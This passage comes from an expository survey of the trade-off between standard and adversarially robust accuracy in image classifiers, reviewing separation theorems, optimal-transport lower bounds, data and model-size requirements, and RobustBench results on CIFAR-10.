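If a perfect classifier exists, something has to explain why training doesn't find it. Yang and colleagues considered two explanations: the trained networks might not be smooth enough, or they might not generalize from training images to new ones. They compared ordinary training with several robust methods. TRADES penalizes a network for answering differently on an image and on its attacked copy. Robust self-training, which they used with labelled images only, combines the loss on clean images with the loss on attacked ones. Gradient regularization penalizes a loss that changes steeply with the image. To measure smoothness, they searched around each test image for the change that moved the network's outputs fastest relative to its size, and averaged the results. A lower value means a smoother network. The CIFAR-10 results were as follows, with accuracies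 in percent:

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 426 |
| Gradient regularization | 80.7 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5 | 43.5 | 93.5 | 26 |
| Robust self-training | 83.9 | 41.8 | 85.3 | 24 |
| TRADES | 84.5 | 48.6 | 91.2 | 13 |

The most robust networks are also the smoothest, as the theorem suggests. But smoothness can't fully explain robustness, since gradient regularization produces a network almost as smooth as adversarial training does, but with half the robust accuracy. Another problem is that adversarial training gets 93.5% of the training images right under attack, but only 43.5% of the test images.

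Poor generalization can have a simple remedy, and Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. The table shows accuracy without and with dropout:

| Images and method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images |
|---|---|---|---|
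| SVHN, adversarial training | 91.7 → 93.1 | 54.2 → 57.9 | 79.9 → 64.4 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 91.8 → 93.5 | 58.1 → 63.2 | 82.0 → 69.2 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83.5 → 85.2 | 43.5 → 43.1 | 93.5 → 87.1 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.5 → 84.7 | 48.6 → 52.3 | 91.2 → 78.8 |

In three of the four rows, both standard and robust accuracy on test images rose with the same data and network. These Pareto improvements are direct evidence that part of the trade-off was an artifact of the method. On CIFAR-10, however, dropout lowered robust accuracy slightly for adversarial training and from 41.8% to 40.2% for robust self-training. These figures come from single training runs, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

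Dropout narrows the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images, as Yang and colleagues emphasize, but mostly by lowering accuracy on the training images. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, the gap shrank by 16 points because robust accuracy fell by about 12 points on training images and rose by 4 on test images. Even with dropout, TRADES is about 9 points below ordinary training in standard accuracy, and an attacker still defeats it on nearly half the images.

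Results on MNIST, an easy dataset, come closest to what the theorem guarantees. The trade-off practically vanished with the larger of two networks, where TRADES reached 99.6% standard accuracy, slightly above the 99.5% of ordinary training, and 98.7% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1. It appeared with the smaller network, where the same version of TRADES reached 97.5% standard accuracy, compared with 99.2% for ordinary training.

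The perfect classifier in the theorem isn't a neural network, so Yang and colleagues also checked whether a standard network could represent something like it. They used robust self-training to train networks with access to the test images. The networks reached 100% standard accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 100% and 99.90% on SVHN. A network of ordinary size can therefore classify nearly all of these images robustly. The experiment doesn't show that it would do well on other images, because it had seen these during training.

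### What separation in a dataset leaves open

The construction in the proof measures distances to every possible cat and every possible dog, but a learner has only a finite set of pictures of each. Measuring distances to those pictures instead produces a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the closest training image. This works well only if pixel distance reflects class, and an experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that it hardly does on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels and measured the separation again. The average distance from an image to its nearest neighbour with a different label is 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random labels, even though a neighbour with a different random label may well show the same kind of object. Requiring the neighbour to show a different kind of object therefore barely increases the average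 distance.

The same experiment shows a larger problem, which is that passing the separation test is little evidence that the classes are learnable. In the randomly labelled CIFAR-10, the closest differently labelled training images are 0.125 apart, and the closest test–training pair is 0.098 apart. Both distances exceed the 0.062 that the theorem requires, so it also guarantees a perfectly robust and accurate classifier for these random labels, although nobody could use it to predict the label of a new image. Yang and colleagues correctly point out that true labels give a larger minimum distance than random ones, but the dataset would pass the test with either.

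The separation arises mostly because the images have so many pixels. The l-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value, and two photographs very rarely agree closely on all 3,072 values, whatever they show.

The invented data of Tsipras and colleagues would also pass. With the earlier values (10,000 weak features, budget 0.04), the difference between two examples of opposite classes in any one weak feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The chance that all 10,000 differences are below 4 is about 4 in 10²¹. A sample of 50,000 examples has about 625 million pairs from opposite classes, and the chance that any pair is less than 4 apart is below one in a hundred billion. The sample would therefore almost certainly be separated by at least 50 times the required 0.08. Yet Tsipras and colleagues proved that standard and robust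 accuracy conflict on this distribution, so a finite sample can be well separated even when the distribution it comes from isn't.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't prove that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust on the whole distribution. They expect close pairs to be too rare to appear in test sets, and they conclude that a robust classifier exists for the distribution only by further assuming that the datasets represent it well. The calculation above shows how much their conclusion depends on that assumption.

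Human perception gives a better reason to think that photographs of different classes are separated. Suppose a cat photograph and a dog photograph were less than 0.062 apart in l-infinity distance. The picture halfway between them would be within 0.031 of both, so an attacker starting from either could reach it within the budget. But researchers choose the budget so that no allowed change alters the right answer, and the halfway picture can't be both a cat and a dog. If the budget meets that requirement for every photograph, the classes are separated. The argument fails for pictures that people find ambiguous. Yang and colleagues note that curated datasets contain few such pictures, which makes the argument stronger for benchmarks than for the pictures a deployed system would receive.

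### Counting the errors that no classifier can avoid

Separation is all or nothing, since a single close pair breaks it. A method from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, turns it into a number. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, applied it to two equally common classes. Two images of different classes conflict if the attacker can turn both into the same picture. A classifier must then fail on at least one of them. Moving an image of one class onto an image of the other costs 0 if they conflict and 1 if they don't. If C is the lowest average cost of moving the whole first class onto the second, then

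lowest possible robust error = (1 − C) / 2.

If there are five cat images and five dog images, and at most two conflicting pairs can be formed without using any image twice, then C is 3/5 and the lowest possible error is 1/5, or one failure in each pair among the ten images. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier reaches this bound exactly, so no other argument could raise it.

They computed the bound for pairs of classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing pictures, using 2,000 training images per class. For l-infinity attacks on MNIST and the clothing pictures, the lowest possible error was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, at which point an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. On CIFAR-10, it was zero up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times the usual budget. Pydi and Jog (2019) derived the same formula with a different proof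 in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*. They found that the lowest possible error for cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 stayed at zero up to a budget of 40/255, or about 0.157.

Yang and colleagues cite these results as further evidence that the trade-off isn't inherent. But a bound of zero on a finite dataset means that the dataset has no conflicting pairs, which the separation measurements had already found on much the same images. The same objection therefore applies. Pydi and Jog warn that the bound for the true distribution may be above zero at high budgets even when the bound for the sample is zero.

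To see how much this could matter, they replaced each image with a bell-shaped cloud of noisy copies and recalculated the bound. For l-2 attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 3, the bound rose from 0 to 25%. This shows that the answer depends on what one assumes about the images that the dataset leaves out. It isn't evidence of a limit in practice, because the budget is six times the usual 0.5, and the standard deviation of the noise is half the average distance between images of the two classes, so the clouds overlap heavily even without an attack.

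A perfect classifier for a dataset may also be hard to find, even with all the images available. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the bound from two classes to many, where conflicts can involve more than two images at once. If an attacker can turn three images from different classes into the same picture, a classifier can be right on only one of them. If the attacker can make any two of them match but not all three, a classifier that guesses at random between the two matching classes can be right half the time on each image. These larger conflicts hardly mattered in practice. For CIFAR-10 at an l-2 budget of 3, including millions of them left the bound unchanged.

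Dai and colleagues then compared the bound with trained networks. On planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, the robust error of a network trained with TRADES never fell much below 60% at an l-2 budget where the lowest possible error was close to zero. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers with a mathematical guarantee of robustness had 60% error at a budget of 1 and 80% at a budget of 2, although the lowest possible error was zero at both.

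At the usual l-infinity budget, Yang and colleagues' networks fitted their training images well but failed on new ones, which pointed to a generalization problem. At larger l-2 budgets, Dai and colleagues found that training can't fit even the training images. Bhagoji and colleagues had already seen adversarial training on two CIFAR-10 classes stop converging above an l-2 budget of 1.5. Dai and colleagues suggest that either the networks can't represent a good enough classifier or the training procedure can't find one. Larger networks helped a little at small budgets and not at all at larger ones, which is some evidence against the first explanation.

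### How both sets of theorems can be true

Yang and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict the impossibility proofs, because it assumes that classes are separated, while the proofs assume that they overlap. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the conflict comes entirely from cases where the strong feature is wrong. If the strong feature were always right, a classifier could use it alone and have 100% standard accuracy and 100% robust accuracy against small l-infinity noise. The classes would then be 2 apart in l-infinity distance, and Yang and colleagues' theorem would apply.

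Tramèr and Boneh's theorem still holds after the same change because their proof doesn't depend on the strong feature making mistakes. Every classifier therefore has an average error of at least 50% across the two attacks.

So both theorems can hold for the same data. When the strong feature is always right, one rule withstands every l-infinity attack, as Yang and colleagues' theorem implies. Another rule, the sum of the weak features, withstands l-1 attacks on about 97.6% of examples. No rule does well against both kinds of attack. The classes are separated in l-infinity distance, but an l-1 attacker can flip the strong feature, which leaves only the weak features to distinguish the classes, and those overlap.

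Separation in l-infinity distance therefore answers Tsipras and colleagues but not Tramèr and Boneh, because robustness to several perturbation types requires a stricter separation between classes.

### Separation against two perturbation types

The derivation below doesn't come from any of the papers cited. It shows when an l-infinity attack on an image x and an l-1 attack on an image x′ of another class can produce the same image.

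1. With a budget of ε∞, the l-infinity attacker can change every pixel of x by up to ε∞. To get as close as possible to x′, the attacker moves each pixel towards its value in x′ and stops if it gets there.
2. At pixel i, the remaining difference is max(|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| − ε∞, 0).
3. The l-1 attacker, starting from x′, has to cover all the remaining differences. The cost is their sum.

The two attacks can therefore meet exactly when

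Σᵢ max(|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| − ε∞, 0) ≤ ε₁,

where ε₁ is the l-1 budget. The condition stays the same if the attackers swap images, because it depends only on the size of the differences. Two images of different classes are safe from an attacker who can choose either type if three things hold:

- their largest difference is more than 2ε∞, so that two l-infinity attacks can't meet;
- the sum of their differences is more than 2ε₁, so that two l-1 attacks can't meet;
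- the sum in the condition above is more than ε₁, so that one attack of each type can't meet.

If every pair of images from different classes passes all three tests, no picture can be produced by perturbing images from two different classes. A classifier that labels each picture with the class it can be produced from then has 100% union robustness on those images. This result is a version of Yang and colleagues' theorem that covers two perturbation types.

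Consider two images of four grey pixels from different classes, with budgets ε∞ = 0.1 and ε₁ = 0.3:

x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) and x′ = (0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60).

The differences are 0.35, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. The largest is more than 0.2, and their sum, 0.65, is more than 0.6, so the images are far enough apart under either norm alone for a perfectly robust classifier. But the third sum is only 0.25, which is less than 0.3, so an l-infinity attack on one image and an l-1 attack on the other can produce the same picture. The l-infinity attacker brightens every pixel of x by 0.1 and gets (0.30, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60). The l-1 attacker gets the same picture by darkening the first pixel of x′ by 0.25.

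If the attackers swap images, they can also meet at (0.45, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50). Whichever label the classifier chooses at each of the two meeting points, it gets one of the two images wrong. It therefore fails on at least two of the four combinations of image and attack, so its average robust accuracy is at most 50%. This example reproduces Tramèr and Boneh's result with no noise and no overlap between the unaltered classes.

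Even the largest possible l-infinity separation between classes doesn't guarantee that a classifier can resist l-1 attacks. If two CIFAR-10 images differed only in twelve pixel values, each 0 in one image and 1 in the other, their l-infinity distance would be 1, the maximum, but an attacker with Maini and colleagues' l-1 budget of 12 could turn one into the other.

Real photographs, however, differ in far more than twelve numbers. With Maini and colleagues' l-infinity budget of 0.03, the first attacker can remove at most 0.03 from each of the 3,072 differences, or about 92 in total, and the second can remove another 12. A mixed pair of attacks therefore can't close the gap between two CIFAR-10 images whose differences add up to more than about 104, an average of 0.034 per number, or about nine steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Photographs of different objects will rarely match that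 closely, so such conflicts are probably rare or absent in CIFAR-10. If so, they can't explain the 5 points of union robustness that Tramèr and Boneh's networks lost on that dataset.

This is an estimate, but the actual number of conflicts would be fairly easy to measure. Bhagoji and colleagues, Pydi and Jog, and Dai and colleagues all report bounds for one norm at a time, although Bhagoji and colleagues' theorem allows very general sets of perturbations, including the union of an l-infinity set and an l-1 set. Bhagoji and colleagues' program compares each pair of images and marks a conflict when the distance between them is at most twice the budget. Replacing that test with the three above would give the lowest possible union error for the dataset.

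Many conflicts would establish an existence limit for that dataset at those budgets. They would also suggest that the budgets are too large. If two attackers can turn pictures from different classes into the same picture, that picture has at most one right answer, so at least one attacker has changed the right answer or made it unclear. Finding no conflicts would prove much less. A sample from Tramèr and Boneh's model with 10,000 weak features would pass easily, because the third sum is typically around 10,900 and the l-1 budget is 2, yet no classifier can resist both attacks on new examples from the same source.

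## The middle case: robust models exist but need more data, size and computation

A perfectly robust classifier, such as the one in Yang and colleagues' proof, can exist without anyone being able to find it, because real training has limited data, network size and computing time. For each of these resources, theorists have found tasks on which robustness requires far more than accuracy alone does, though most of the tasks are artificial.

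### Accuracy from one example

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a task with two equally common classes and d features per example. The average example of class +1 is a list of numbers θ that the learner doesn't know, and the average example of class −1 is −θ. The entries of θ are about 1 in size. Each feature also has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ that grows with the fourth root of d.

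A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label and averages the results to get an estimate w of θ. It classifies a new example x by the sign of the sum of all wᵢxᵢ. Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. With a single training example, the noise in each entry of w is five times as large as the signal, but over 10,000 features the noise mostly cancels. For a new example of class +1, the sum has a mean of about 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,550, so its sign is wrong less than once in 10,000 cases.

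An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.25 can lower the sum by 0.25 times the total size of the entries of w. With one training example, that total is about 40,700, so the attacker can lower the sum by about 10,200, which raises the error to about 53%. With five training examples, the entries of w are less noisy and total only about 19,600. The attacker can lower the sum by only 4,900, and the error under attack falls below 0.01%.

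Robustness requires increasingly more data than standard accuracy as the dimension grows. One example is still enough for standard accuracy, but Schmidt and colleagues proved that the averaging learner needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d to be robust. They also proved that no learner can do noticeably better than chance under attack with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples. With d = 100 million and σ = 50, the averaging learner needs about 100 examples to get its error under attack down to 50%.

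The proof of the lower bound depends on how much the learner can know about θ. After n examples, its best forecast for a new example of class +1 is a bell-shaped distribution centered on some point z, and its forecast for class −1 is the same distribution centered on −z. If examples are scarce, every entry of z is smaller than ε, so the attacker can shift both distributions to the origin, where they coincide. Two classes also coincide in Tramèr and Boneh's proof, but that overlap is permanent, whereas this one comes from the learner's ignorance of θ and disappears as examples accumulate. Anyone who knew θ could resist the attack almost every time, so a robust classifier exists, and the difficulty is learning it from too few examples.

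The bound holds on average over random choices of θ, so it describes typical members of this invented family, and a small change to the family removes it. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for accuracy. But a learner that first rounds every feature to +1 or −1 erases any change smaller than 1, and then needs only a single example for both accuracy and robustness. The extra data requirement in this model therefore comes from restricting the method to linear classifiers.

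Adding a fixed rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images that a network needed to become robust on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on growing subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Reaching a given level of robust accuracy always took many more images than reaching the same level of standard accuracy. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

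### A rule that the learner has to memorize

The square root of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions is only about 55, so a gap like the one in the Gaussian model would be manageable. Prach and Lampert constructed a task with an exponential gap, a result they called "No Free Robustness". For n training examples, their task has d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 features. With 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, log₂ n is about 15.6, so the task has 16 + 7 = 23 features.

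The first 22 features are large. Each is +1 or −1 at random, which allows 2²² = 4,194,304 combinations. A rule φ labels each combination arbitrarily, as if by coin toss. The last feature is tiny and equals δ times the label, for instance 0.001 or −0.001.

An accurate classifier needs no training, because the sign of the tiny feature always reveals the label. A perfectly robust classifier exists too. It rounds the large features to +1 or −1 and looks up the label in φ, which withstands any change smaller than 1. Learning that classifier is the difficulty:

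1. The attacker sets the tiny feature to 0, at a cost of only δ. The learner now has to rely on the 22 large features.
2. The 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of the combinations. The proof generously assumes that the learner gets all of these right.
3. For the other 98.8%, the label is a coin toss unrelated to anything in the training set, so the learner is wrong half the time.
4. The average adversarial error is therefore at least 0.988 / 2, or about 49%.

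To get this error down to 1%, the learner would have to see about 98% of the combinations, which takes about 16 million random examples. Each additional large feature doubles that number. Yet any two examples of different classes differ by 2 in at least one large feature, so the whole distribution is r-separated with r = 1. Yang and colleagues' theorem therefore applies, even though 50,000 examples are almost useless to the learner.

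This is a worst case, averaged over all possible rules. Nearly all of those rules have no pattern to learn, but the labels of photographs clearly do. Bubeck and colleagues proved that if one of K known candidate classifiers is robust, the number of examples a learner needs grows only with the logarithm of K. If the label depended on just three of the 22 large features, there would be about 394,000 candidate rules, whose natural logarithm is 13. For an arbitrary φ, the logarithm is about 2.9 million. Bubeck and colleagues also proved that a moderate number of examples is enough for data that a neural network of limited size could generate, which is a more plausible description of photographs. However, their learner may have to check every candidate, so it needs less data but more computation.

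Prach and Lampert also proved that exponentially many examples are always enough. They assume that all d features lie between 0 and 1 and that some classifier withstands every l-infinity change of up to δ, so examples of different classes are at least 2δ apart. They then divide the space into boxes with sides of length δ. If a test image shares a box with a training image, the two have the same label, and a nearest-neighbour classifier still answers correctly after any attack of up to δ/2. With 37⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ training images, at least 99% of test images share a box with a training image.

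For δ = 8/255 and 3,072 features, that number is above 10⁴⁶⁰⁰. Photographs fill only a small part of the space, so they need far fewer. Prach and Lampert estimated that CIFAR-10 images vary in about 28 effective dimensions, based on how quickly nearest-neighbour distances shrink as the dataset grows. A nearest-neighbour classifier would still need at least 10³¹ images to find neighbours at an l-2 distance of about 1. Networks generalize much better than nearest-neighbour classifiers, so this figure doesn't predict how many images they would need.

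### Training-set size and faint patterns in photographs

To see whether real images behave like the invented task, Prach and Lampert trained networks whose scores cannot change faster than the image does. If such a network's top score exceeds the others by a wide enough margin, no small change to the image can alter its answer. The share of images it classifies correctly with that margin is its certified robust accuracy, a guaranteed minimum for its robust accuracy. They used an l-2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14.

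They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and ran more passes over the smaller ones to keep computation constant. Each doubling of the number of images added about 5 points of certified robust accuracy. More computation on a fixed set of images helped much less, and the gains flattened out. Network size didn't prevent fitting the training images, since one network reached almost 100% certified accuracy on them even at a budget of 1. These results suggest that the limit was data, at least for this kind of network.

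Prach and Lampert then looked for a counterpart to the tiny feature. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of images varies most and ranks them. They trained ordinary and certified networks on CIFAR-10 images reduced to some of these components (all figures in percent):

| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard accuracy, ordinary network | Certified accuracy, training images | Certified accuracy, test images |
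|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |

The components after the 512th resemble the tiny feature. They contain only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network reaches 85% accuracy with them, while the certified network fails to learn from them. The first 16 components resemble the large features, since the certified network fits many training images with them but does poorly on new ones. CIFAR-10 therefore contains both kinds of feature in the theorem.

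The faint components explain less of the trade-off than this suggests. When Prach and Lampert removed them, the ordinary network's accuracy fell only 3 points, to 91%, compared with 61% for the certified network. The ordinary network's lead therefore can't depend mainly on patterns beyond the 512th component, although some earlier components may also be too faint for a robust classifier to use.

### What unlabelled images can replace

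Schmidt and colleagues counted labelled examples, but Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in the same Gaussian model the extra examples need no labels. Their method, self-training, first trains an ordinary classifier on the few labelled examples, uses it to label the rest, and then trains on all the examples. In the case with 10,000 features, one labelled example is enough to train a classifier that labels unaltered examples almost perfectly. A much less accurate classifier would also work, because wrong labels weaken the estimate of θ without changing its direction, and the noise still averages out. The number of unlabelled examples required is within a constant factor of the number of labelled examples that would be enough.

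Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, explain why this works by splitting robust error into two parts. One is the error on unaltered images, which involves labels. The other is how often an allowed change alters the classifier's answer, which can be measured without them.

Carmon and colleagues tested the idea on SVHN by removing the labels from 531,000 extra images. Training on these images raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point, so the benefit evidently came from the images themselves. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10. When added to 4,000 labelled images, unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of additional labelled images gave.

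The theory assumes that the unlabelled examples come from the same source as the labelled ones. If only a fraction α of them are relevant and the rest are noise, Carmon and colleagues' method needs 1/α times as many relevant examples. If one example in ten is relevant, it needs ten times as many relevant examples and a hundred times as many in total. In practice, the sources need not match exactly. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) describes settings in which images from a different source help even more than images from the same one.

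Self-training makes a data limit easier to overcome, because images cost less than labels, but it still requires the images. In Prach and Lampert's task, labels are free because the tiny feature labels every example perfectly, but the learner still has to see most of the four million combinations.

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) used unlabelled data to reduce the loss of standard accuracy that robust training often causes. In their theoretical setting, the correct answer is an exact linear function of the input, and no allowed change to the input alters it, so one rule can have perfect standard and robust accuracy. Training on altered examples can still raise standard error when data is scarce, because many rules fit the few examples and the altered copies can favour a worse one. Robust self-training avoids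 this by training the model to stay close to an ordinary model's answers on unlabelled inputs and to keep those answers the same under attack. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues proved that, in their setting, this method improves robustness without raising standard error. The proof assumes that labels contain no noise, so it doesn't cover Tsipras and colleagues' setting, where the strong feature is sometimes wrong.

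Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, in both of Schmidt and colleagues' models, extra data can widen the gap in standard error between robustly trained and ordinary classifiers before narrowing it. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar trend as their training sets grew. Their observation is therefore weak evidence for an existence limit.

### The worst-case price of robustness in data

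Two papers from 2026 settle how much extra data robustness can require when nothing is known about where the data comes from. The learner is compared with the best classifier in a fixed class, such as all linear classifiers. The VC dimension v measures the size of the class. It is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. Ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to v. The best earlier bounds for robust learning grew exponentially with v.

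*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently lowered the bound on training examples to a constant multiple of v when some member of the class is perfectly robust. The second paper also matched the rate for ordinary learning when no member is perfectly robust. In the worst case, robust learning therefore needs at most a constant factor more data than ordinary learning.

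These theorems allow any set of perturbations, including an l-infinity set combined with an l-1 set, so union robustness requires no more data in the worst case than plain accuracy does. But the learner only approaches the best union robustness that any classifier in its class achieves, which is at most 50% in Tramèr and Boneh's model.

Schmidt and colleagues' gap still holds because it concerns a particular source of data. Linear classifiers on 10,000 features have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so the new theorems guarantee success only after some multiple of 10,000 examples. In the Gaussian model, one example is enough for accuracy and a handful for robustness. In the worst case, accuracy already needs so many examples that robustness needs no more, but on an easier source accuracy can need far fewer than robustness does. Prach and Lampert's theorem also still holds, since a class that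 contains a robust classifier for every φ has a VC dimension of about four million.

Both papers reach the lower bound with bagging, which trains many robust classifiers on random samples of the training set and takes a majority vote. An attacker may be able to find a weak spot in any one classifier, but one altered picture rarely hits a weak spot in most of them at once. Standard adversarial training, in theory, amounts to choosing the single classifier with the lowest robust error on the training set. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that for some classes of classifiers this fails however much data there is.

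However, Montasser proved that for some classes, bagging has to train 2ᵛ⁺¹ − 1 classifiers. With fewer, it can fail regardless of the amount of data. For linear classifiers, the number grows only in proportion to v. Neither theorem gives a useful guarantee for today's image classifiers, because a large network's VC dimension far exceeds the number of training images. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave it to future work to turn the idea into a better form of adversarial training.

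### Smooth fitting takes a large model

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting training data with a smooth function, one whose Lipschitz constant L is small, takes many more parameters than fitting it at all. For n examples in d dimensions and a model with p parameters, they showed that, apart from constants and logarithms,

L ≥ √(nd / p).

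To keep L near 1, the model needs about n × d parameters. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, that is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million parameters. With 1.54 million, L would be at least about 10.

The argument is short if the labels are random:

1. Under a condition called isoperimetry, which many high-dimensional distributions satisfy, a slowly changing function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. It is therefore unlikely to match a random mix of +1 and −1 labels. For one fixed function, the chance of matching all n is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
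2. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions.
3. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L².

The bound is essentially the best possible, because a function with n(d + 1) parameters can store every example and place a smooth bump around each one.

This law covers a broad range of data rather than one contrived task, but curated photographs may not meet its condition that the labels contain noise. The model must also fit the training set so closely that it memorizes some of that noise. If the labels are clean, a small smooth model might already be perfect. The law also doesn't apply if a developer stops training before the model starts to fit the noise. It concerns l-2 smoothness and training error, which are only indirectly related to robust accuracy on new images.

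Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with real data but called the comparison highly speculative. They replaced the number of pixels with a smaller effective dimension and estimated that robust models need 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters for MNIST. In earlier experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke predicted at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, well above the 10⁸ to 10⁹ of the robust networks of the time. But they also cited an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. Multiplying that by 14 million gives 560 million parameters, which is within the range of those networks. The law's predictions are too sensitive to the choice of dimension to show that the networks' size limited their robustness.

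Bubeck and Sellke's proof requires the network's weights to stay within a reasonable size, and they showed that the law can fail for three-layer networks without this condition. They left the two-layer case open, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses it.

### Learnable in principle, but not in a reasonable time

Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in which a robust classifier exists and data is not the obstacle. It relies on different distributions with matching averages. For example, suppose one variable is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and another is 0 with probability 2/3 and −√3 or +√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and an average cube of 0, as does a standard bell curve. Yet every possible value of one is at least 0.73 from every possible value of the other, so a single value is enough to identify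 which variable it came from, even after a small change.

In the full construction, the two classes follow slightly blurred versions of such distributions, which agree with the bell curve on many more averages. The classes differ only along a few secret directions in a high-dimensional space and are ordinary noise in every other direction. A learner who knew the secret directions could classify robustly, and in principle could find them by testing every candidate on a number of examples proportional to d. But an algorithm that works with averages over the data detects almost no difference between the classes unless it happens to test the right direction, and there are exponentially many to try.

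Finally, Bubeck and colleagues added a feature that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can use it to achieve high accuracy, but an attacker with a budget above ρ can erase it. As in Prach and Lampert's task, the data contain an easy but fragile feature and a robust pattern that is hard to learn. Here, however, the examples contain enough information to learn the robust pattern, but finding it takes too long.

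The proof covers statistical query algorithms, which learn only from approximate averages over the data. These include gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for every algorithm but did not prove it. The task is also a worst case, designed so that averages don't reveal the robust pattern, and nothing suggests that photographs share this property. Bubeck and colleagues regard finding a similar proof for natural data as the most important open problem for their thesis.

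## Whether better methods and more data have eased the trade-offs in image classification

Researchers have tested defenses on CIFAR-10 in much the same way since 2017, so their results can help compare the three positions. The results show whether standard and robust accuracy rose together when the network and training images stayed the same, how much more they rose when developers added images and enlarged networks, and whether they are nearing a ceiling.

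### Standard and robust accuracy since 2017

RobustBench tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a score when someone finds a stronger attack. The table shows selected entries for CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 as of April 2026, with accuracies in percent. In a name such as WideResNet-34-10, the first number is the network's depth and the second is its width.

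| Year and method | Network | Additional images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.1 | 44.0 |
| 2019, TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.9 | 53.1 |
| 2019, self-training | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 real | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| 2020, tuned adversarial training | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.3 | 57.1 |
| 2020, tuned adversarial training | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 91.1 | 65.9 |
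| 2021, generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| 2022, better augmentation | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 88.7 | 57.8 |
| 2023, better generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| 2024, scaling study | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.7 | 73.7 |

The three WideResNet-34-10 rows show what methods achieved without additional images. TRADES gained 9 points of robust accuracy but lost 2 points of standard accuracy, so it may only have moved along the frontier. The 2022 entry, which varies the training images in a better way, beats the 2017 network by 1.6 points of standard accuracy and 13.8 points of robust accuracy. This is a Pareto improvement with the same network and images, although the leaderboard doesn't record how long each network trained. Most of the gain in robust accuracy came by 2020, when a method that also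 perturbs the network's weights during training reached 56.2%. No later entry with this network and no additional images exceeds 58.0%.

Additional images helped more. In the two 2020 rows, which come from the same paper and use the same network, adding real images raised standard accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7.

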